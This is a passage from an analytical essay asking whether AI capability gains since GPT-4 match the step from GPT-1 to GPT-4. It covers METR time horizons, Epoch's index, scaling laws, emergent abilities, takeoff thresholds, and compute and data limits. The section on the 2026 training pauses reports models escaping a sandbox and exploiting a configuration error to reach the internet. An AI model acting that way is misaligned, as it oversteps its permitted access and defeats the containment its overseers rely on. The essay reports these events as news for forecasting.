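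METR has since added longer tasks, and it published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which draws partly on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be 9.4 doublings above GPT-4.

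That pace is slightly surprising. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated the same rate from the January figures, up from about threefold a year before 2024, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of companies' compute. If Faisal's figures are right, growth has not slowed yet. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

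### How far the horizon applies to real work

METR doesn't claim that its horizon covers work in general. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to them, so they are often much slower than someone who knows the project would be. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* describes a software case in which maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke conventions.

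OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is therefore around two or three hours on this work, less than a tenth of a working week. Success rates varied by kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

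In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly exaggerate what models can do. He says this is because benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while most real work is messier. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

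Naam is right that time horizons are shorter on messy work, but his case about their growth is weaker. Most of the progress since GPT-4 shows up on messy work too. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they had a higher success rate on tasks twice as long. If the tasks were comparable, the horizon on OpenAI's own research more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. Nobody tested GPT-4 on the same work, but it would probably have done worse there than on METR's tidy tasks, so its horizon on that work was probably below 3.5 minutes. A rise from 3.5 minutes to two and a half hours would be 5.4 doublings, and a lower starting point would mean more.

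### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon covers a narrow range of work, whereas Epoch AI's index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method, point out that a single benchmark can only compare models within a limited range of ability. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, while a good model and a superb one both score 100% on an easy one. The method links the easy benchmarks to the hard ones through the many models that have taken more than one.

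The calculation estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. A model gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI uses the formula

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its index value), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and adjusts the maximum where it knows that a benchmark contains errors.

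Epoch AI chose the size of a point on its capabilities index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scores 125.8, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra. That gain of 41 points is about twice the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

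On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-4 would score 8%, GPT-5 50%, and GPT-6 Astra 85%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, nearly all of that improvement would happen within a few points on the capability scale.

The index can't measure the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, because it has no value for GPT-1. Its benchmarks include several old ones, such as LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a scene). These could in principle place GPT-3 on the scale, and perhaps GPT-2, though from few scores. GPT-1's scores came from separate training for each task, so they aren't comparable with the scores of models that were only given a prompt.

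A very rough substitute is to project the index backwards. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that rate, the score would have risen about 38 points in the 4.75 years from GPT-1 to GPT-4, close to the 41 points gained since GPT-4. But nobody observed the rate in those early years, so the calculation shows only that a second step of equal size is plausible on this scale.

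The value of 167 is also no longer the highest, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic that included such models and found that capabilities, measured on this index, had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). The public record may therefore understate how far the leading company has gone.

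### School grades

Readers already understand school grades. Grades can describe GPT-1, which neither METR nor Epoch AI can place, and they seem evenly spaced because each takes a child about a year. They also suggest what comes next. After looking at Aschenbrenner's graph, Demski expected AI in 2027 to resemble a smart doctoral student about as closely as GPT-4 had resembled a smart high-school pupil, although he could not say how anyone would justify the graph's labels.

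Benson-Tilsen called the comparison "utterly wrong". He thinks the graph holds on some dimensions but fails on others, which are important both in themselves and as signs of what underlies a model's performance.

A grade is a useful summary of a child's abilities because one ability is good evidence of the others. A student who can explain university mathematics has almost certainly worked through exercises, can apply the ideas to an unfamiliar problem, and learned all of this from a few shelves of books. A language model can have one of these abilities without the others. Demski himself could have a long and accurate conversation with a language model about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked for something not quite in the textbooks. He compared it to a student who has memorised the book and done none of the exercises. He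 also conceded that people easily solved visual puzzles that the models could not, and that the models' grasp of the physical world had lagged behind their supposed grade.

Benson-Tilsen added that a person who knew everything a current model knows could do many things the model can't. If so, "undergraduate in every subject" overstates GPT-4's ability to use its knowledge and understates how much it knows, since no undergraduate has known that much.

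Demski was not persuaded that the missing abilities were fundamental. He suspected Benson-Tilsen of picking whatever models could not yet do and treating it as a permanent barrier. He had not tried the category theory questions on reasoning models, and his example is now well over a year old. But the objection to school grades holds even if models have since gained all the missing abilities. A single grade can't show which abilities a model has, so it can't measure the distance to a level that requires all of them. It also can't measure recent progress, because once a model has reached graduate school level in every subject, the scale has no higher grade for its successors.

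### Whether the field has already taken a second step

The answer is probably yes for tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, most of which are in software. The time horizon has doubled more times since GPT-4 than it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Even at the low end of the error range for Claude Opus 4.6, the number of doublings since GPT-4 is only about a fifth of a doubling below the earlier figure. The answer is no for training compute, even if the secret runs of 2026 continued the trend. For work that depends on judgement, we have no measurements of the earlier models to compare with.

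Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between how much compute goes into training a model and how well the model performs. Companies have improved models with tools, longer reasoning, and better training methods, which add little to training compute. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also improves models most directly on the kind of work METR uses for its test, so the horizon METR measures has probably grown faster than general ability. Benson-Tilsen made the related complaint that all benchmarks, to be practical, need short tasks of a familiar type with a clear measure of success, which makes them a worse guide to general intelligence.

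A deeper reason is that no measure of ability has units of equal size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, contrasts this with temperature, where each degree adds the same amount of heat. A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a very low success rate would transform the world, and Lewis points out that raising the rate afterwards would matter less.

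The time horizon has this problem too. Counting in doublings makes the change from 2 seconds to 4 seconds equal to the change from 8 hours to 16. In hours, the models gained 3.5 minutes up to GPT-4 and 16 hours after it, which would make the second step hundreds of times larger. METR has a good reason to prefer doublings, because an exponential curve fits the trend over time much better than a straight line does. But that fit isn't evidence that each doubling adds the same amount of ability.

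Lewis's argument counts against a precise answer more than against a rough one. A change from a few minutes of programming to a day or more is hard to describe as a small fraction of the change from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Many people still had the impression of a slowdown, likely in part because progress came in small steps. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in three large jumps, while METR added about 20 models to its chart between March 2025 and May 2026, each a little better than some earlier one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was a real possibility. Instead he saw several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's but no very large jump. He still estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, and it passed eight hours within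 months.

The choice of measure therefore determines whether the forecast in GPT steps is about existing systems or future ones. By time horizon, the next step after GPT-4 is already complete, so whether the forecast is right depends on what the systems of 2026 can do. More than half of that step is still to come if it is measured by training compute.

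## Whether equal growth in scale brings equal growth in ability

The forecast in GPT steps assumes that if companies multiply their inputs by as much as they did between 2018 and 2023, ability will rise by as much as it did then. Researchers can use a model's size and the amount of text it trains on to predict very well how accurately it will guess the next token. They find it much harder to predict what that accuracy will let the model do, and most of the disagreement is about this.

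### What the scaling laws predict

Researchers measure a model's accuracy by its loss. For each token, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a power law. If developers spend the training compute $C$ in the best way, the law is

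$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts it by 11% again. So equal growth in scale does bring an equal percentage gain, but each gain costs ten times as much as the last and is 11% of a smaller number. Kaplan and colleagues described this as diminishing returns.

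The law could not hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Many sentences could reasonably end in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute at about 230,000 petaflop/s-days.

By then DeepMind had published the more accurate Chinchilla laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

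$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible term, an estimate of the loss that an ideal predictor would still have on this text. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited training. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on size, so that a tenfold budget would buy a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text, not the equal growth that the Chinchilla laws recommend.

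Hoffmann and colleagues tested growing parameters and training data in equal proportion by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

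The same formula shows what more compute would buy if developers kept increasing size and text equally:

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in scale roughly halves the avoidable loss. A 230,000-fold increase, like the one from GPT-1 to GPT-4, would divide it by about six, and a second such increase would divide it by about six again. In absolute terms, the second fall would be only about a sixth as large as the first. These figures are rough, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, disputes how precisely Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants.

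If ability rose in proportion to the fall in loss, the second step would be much smaller than the first. But Kaplan and colleagues suggested that how far the loss is above its floor might be a more meaningful measure, and that near the floor a small decrease in loss could greatly improve what a model can do. The scaling laws can't settle this because their only measure of ability is how well a model predicts text.

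### Why a smooth loss can hide new abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or depend on familiar facts and phrases. Suppose a model can predict one token in a thousand only by reasoning correctly, and it learns to do this, raising the probability it gives the right token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average falls by only 0.0045. That is about a quarter of a percent of Chinchilla's loss, too small a drop for anyone looking at the curve to notice that the model had learned to reason.

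*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* uses this to explain the order in which models learn. Learning facts reduces the loss a lot, so a model memorises a great many of them before it gains much from learning to reason or follow instructions, which only occasionally help predict the next token. If that is right, the most important abilities may come with the last small reductions in loss. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar comparison with economic growth, which can be smooth in total even though the total doesn't reveal the inventions behind it.

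### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

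Their most useful case for judging claims about missing ideas is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model that read text in both directions. Google's PaLM, the same general kind of model as GPT-3 but trained with about eight times the compute, later scored above chance. The diagnosis of a missing idea was reasonable but wrong, though the next such diagnosis could still be right.

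In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is independently right with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, which looks like zero on a test with a few hundred questions. At 0.90 it gets 35% right, and a further gain of only nine points per token, to 0.99, raises that to 90%.

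"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring methods can make steady progress look sudden, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. When wrong tokens were counted instead of whole answers being marked, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With the strict marking but many more questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which can make steady progress look sudden. One rule required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest.

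Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose among options. Later experiments give them some support. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The exam questions showed the same pattern under a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the correct option. Another continuous score, which Schaeffer's team had used, improved before the threshold,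 but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean the model is better at the task.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during training. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same time.

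Schaeffer's explanation is less reassuring about dangerous abilities than it sounds. An attacker breaking into a network needs every step to work, so the strict scoring rule is the one that matters in practice, and the harm could still arrive quickly. Schaeffer's work does offer a better chance of anticipating it, provided that somebody knows which steps the task requires and measures performance on each one in advance.

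### Small gains per step and long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to agents that work through many steps. If a model completes each step with probability $p$ and any error ruins the task, it finishes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Success per step | Success on a ten-step task | Steps in a task completed half the time |
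|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 7 |
| 99% | 90% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about 693 |

Halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can handle, whether the rate falls from 10% to 5% or from 0.1% to 0.05%. The second improvement would barely change the model's score on a test of single steps.

This is probably the best argument that equal growth in scale can keep bringing equal growth in ability. If every tenfold increase in compute divides the error rate by the same factor, it also multiplies the length of feasible tasks by that factor, even as scores on short questions flatten. The argument could also explain why METR's time horizon kept doubling while many users saw only small improvements between models.

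Real work doesn't fit the formula exactly. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than the table suggests. But if a task contains a step that the agent can't do at all, greater reliability on the other steps won't help. Tasks do seem to differ in this way, since GPT-5 always succeeded at some of METR's tasks and always failed at others of similar length. Random slips alone would have produced similar success rates. So some of the growth in time horizons must come from models learning to do new kinds of step, and the formula doesn't predict how long that will continue.

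### Thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think a small further step could matter more than everything before it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to a nuclear reaction. The neutron multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. A tiny change in this factor can have a huge effect, even though the physics stays the same. After a thousand generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 if the factor is 0.99 and grow to about 21 billion if it is 1.01.

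AI could cross a threshold like this if it became good enough at designing its successors for each generation to speed up the next. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that intelligence itself may have thresholds, and they cite the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence. The human brain has much the same parts as the chimpanzee brain, but it is three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex. It grew gradually over many generations, yet humans have travelled to the moon, which is far beyond anything chimpanzees can do.

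If AI has a threshold of this kind, the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 is a poor measure of the remaining gap. Yudkowsky and Soares admit nobody knows where the threshold is. They say a model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need a different architecture and a decade of research. They also accept that whatever changed in human evolution may not be a threshold for AI, which has had some knowledge of language and science from early on.

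There is some reason to doubt that a model three or four times larger would be enough to set off a takeoff. By an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size, language models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is equivalent to five or six successive increases, each as large proportionally as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. None of them set off a takeoff. The next one still might, since a threshold has to be crossed only once, but this record gives no reason to expect a takeoff at any particular point.

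In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a gradualist reply to the argument from chimpanzees. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, so it is unsurprising that they have almost none. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, and many of them are trying many approaches at once. Christiano therefore expects very powerful systems to appear, and change the world, before incredibly powerful ones do. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select for engineering ability either, yet a small change to an ape's brain made engineering possible. If such changes exist, AI developers could also find one by accident.

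Carl Shulman, another researcher who expects fairly continuous progress, used brain biology to support scaling in a 2021 conversation, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. In rodents, larger brains have less densely packed neurons, but in primates the number of neurons grows almost in proportion to brain mass. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as an elephant's, although the elephant's has twice the mass. On this account, humans gained much of their advantage from more of the same hardware and more time to learn. Shulman thought this fitted the experience of enlarging neural networks, though he said the evidence did not clearly show it.

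Shulman also argued that software, as measured on fixed tests, rarely makes ten years of progress in one. He trusted the scaling laws to hold for the next couple of orders of magnitude because they had held over eight or nine, but he was not confident about ten more. Another jump the size of the one from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would cover more than five orders of magnitude, which falls between those two ranges.

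The gradualists have the better record so far. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would not be very surprised if GPT-4 did well on benchmarks but did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep rising with the scores, and they did. AI has also earned tens of billions of dollars a year before reaching general human ability, as Shulman and Christiano would expect. However, the two sides predict much the same things until shortly before a threshold, so these successes are only weak evidence that no threshold exists. Even Shulman, a gradualist, thought that broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year.

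### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model at the time. Many users saw little difference from the model they already had, although it cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. He found it slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

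This is weaker evidence than it seemed. Measured in orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase is only a little over half the usual step between GPT versions, so a smaller improvement was to be expected. People were also comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which had two years of improvements behind it, rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI's results at release are clearer evidence, and they include o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

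| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |

GPT-4.5 improved a good deal on both tests. But o3-mini, which answered far fewer factual questions correctly, did much better at mathematics. After these results, a company that wanted better reasoning had little reason to spend additional money on a larger pretraining run.

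OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. GPT-5 shows that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models that took less compute than making them bigger. Its results are not evidence that much larger training runs bring disappointing gains, because it did not have one.

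Some sceptics go further and argue that general reasoning levelled off at about GPT-4. In their view, later models have more knowledge and more training on familiar kinds of problem, but are hardly better at reasoning through new ones. The modest reception of GPT-4.5 fits this view, but its fourfold improvement in competition mathematics counts against it, because GPT-4.5 did not have the new training in reasoning.

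The results of reinforcement learning are even harder to reconcile with an early plateau. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that the model's accuracy in competition mathematics rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The models had to write proofs for new problems, and human experts graded the proofs. These scores are hard to explain as practice on familiar problems, although olympiad problems are much better defined than research problems.

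Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In OpenAI's results for o1, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Reinforcement learning may also depend on the scale of pretraining more than the contrast with GPT-4.5 suggests. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason in steps helped only once training compute reached about 10²³ operations, far more than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A larger pretraining run can therefore give disappointing results by itself and still make the next method work.

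If developers repeated only the growth in pretraining compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4, ability would probably improve less the second time. Since GPT-4, they have increased several inputs together, and ability on tasks with checkable answers has improved at least as much as before. For another equal increase in scale to bring an equal gain in ability, developers will need to keep finding inputs that are still easy to increase.

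## Whether the growth in compute, data and methods can be repeated

OpenAI got from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by using far more compute, far more training text and more efficient methods. Compute can probably keep growing fast until about 2028, but companies have used up most of the available text. Improvement in methods is the hardest to forecast, because published estimates of its rate differ by a factor of twenty.

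### Compute and money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 looks slower, at about fourfold a year.

Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing bought by a dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, roughly the full annual growth rate. If spending levelled off, compute would grow by about 50% a year instead of fivefold.

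Spending on training can't rise 3.5-fold a year for long, because it is growing faster than the industry that supplies the computing power. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) that the four companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. That is a 77% increase, compared with the 3.5-fold annual growth in training spending.

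Companies have made up part of the difference by running their chips for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If runs had stayed the same length, the 4.8-fold annual growth in training compute it measured would have been about 3.4-fold.

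The hardware for the next two years or so of growth already exists or is under construction. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of full speed for three and a half months, Colossus 2 could carry out about 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 275 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. Hyperion could manage about 680 times as many, or 2.8 orders of magnitude more, which is roughly half of the growth in compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Companies also need chips for their customers and for experiments, so their training runs will be smaller than this.

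Beyond that, power and construction times start to matter. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI considers sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts likely to be possible by 2030 (*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*). A company can exceed the limit of a single site by splitting a training run across several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI guesses that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. At the time of that estimate, OpenAI's computing equipment was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035.

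### The slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has made the most detailed case that this growth is temporary. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while their cost was rising from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought investors would refuse to fund unless AI had become hugely profitable by then.

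Once funding stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. That is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.55. He expected compute to increase about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Like Nesov, a commenter expected a large slowdown, but objected that factories would keep expanding even if investment levelled off. With chip production growing 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. That would be a 2.8-fold slowdown, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. The commenter also expected competition to cut chipmakers' profits. Nesov replied that removing those profits would shorten his 22-year estimate by less than three years.

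The money is easier to raise than it looked in 2025. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange in November, more than half the price of Nesov's 2028 system. A $770 billion system would still cost more than nine times what Anthropic raised.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) revised his forecast year by year. He assumes that companies will use about a third of their compute for pretraining at first and somewhat less later.

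| Year of model | Pretraining compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Ideal amount of training data (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 60 | 160 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 290 | 350 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 950 | 900 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 4,800 | 2,000 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 10,500 | 3,000 |

These are guesses, and the later ones depend on chips that nobody has built yet. His figure for 2028 is less than half of what he expected a year earlier, but he now expects growth to slow gradually instead of stopping abruptly, averaging 2.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2031. Even so, the 2031 model would be only four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 was five to six above GPT-1.

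### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 companies began to stop training for a different reason, distrust of their own safeguards. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused again, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says training restarted on 1 October.

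Anthropic has delayed some of its training. The company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

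These pauses barely affect a forecast measured in years. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 20% in six weeks and about 5% in eleven days. Builders also keep working on data centres while a company pauses training, so the company can make up some of the lost time with a larger run. The pauses could matter more as a precedent. Amodei wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new training run. If regulators could hold up a run until the company fixed the problems the assessment found, the delays could become longer and affect every company.

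### Text as a one-time gain

Much of the improvement in language models came from learning from what people had already written, and a company can do that only once. Benson-Tilsen therefore compared human text to a dam whose gates are already fully open. By 2025, training datasets had grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-3. That year, the developers of two openly available models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, reported using 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Another hundredfold increase would take about 4,000 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes that companies can find up to 200 trillion different ones, perhaps half of them text.

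So the largest models of 2025 were not yet training on all the available data, but they were close to it. By Nesov's figures, those of 2026 still have enough data, but those of 2027 would ideally have 1.75 times as much as exists, and those of 2031 fifteen times as much.

Developers can make up for a shortage of text by training on the same text several times. In a 2023 experiment, up to about five passes worked nearly as well as fresh text, and up to fifteen still helped somewhat. Nesov expects developers to make up the rest of the shortage with larger models, so the 2031 model would train on all the data about four times and be about four times larger than it would otherwise need to be. But the experiment used collections of less than a trillion tokens. One commenter suspected that a much larger collection already repeats most of its ideas in different words, in which case extra passes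 would help less.

Some methods that save compute worsen the shortage of training text. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, networks that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They learn more from the same compute but need more text. By the estimates Nesov uses, a model that activates an eighth of its parameters needs about three times as much text for each active parameter as an ordinary network, and one that activates a thirtieth needs about six times as much. A forecast that simply multiplies gains in compute by gains in efficiency leaves out this extra need for text.

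Nesov guesses that the shortage will reduce the 2026 to 2028 gain in effective pretraining compute from about 30-fold to 20-fold. He compares this to the difference in ability between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). He expects the next three years to bring a somewhat smaller improvement.

Benson-Tilsen adds that even a model that learned everything in the published record would have seen very little of how people make discoveries. Mathematicians, for example, publish their proofs but rarely the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them.

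### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

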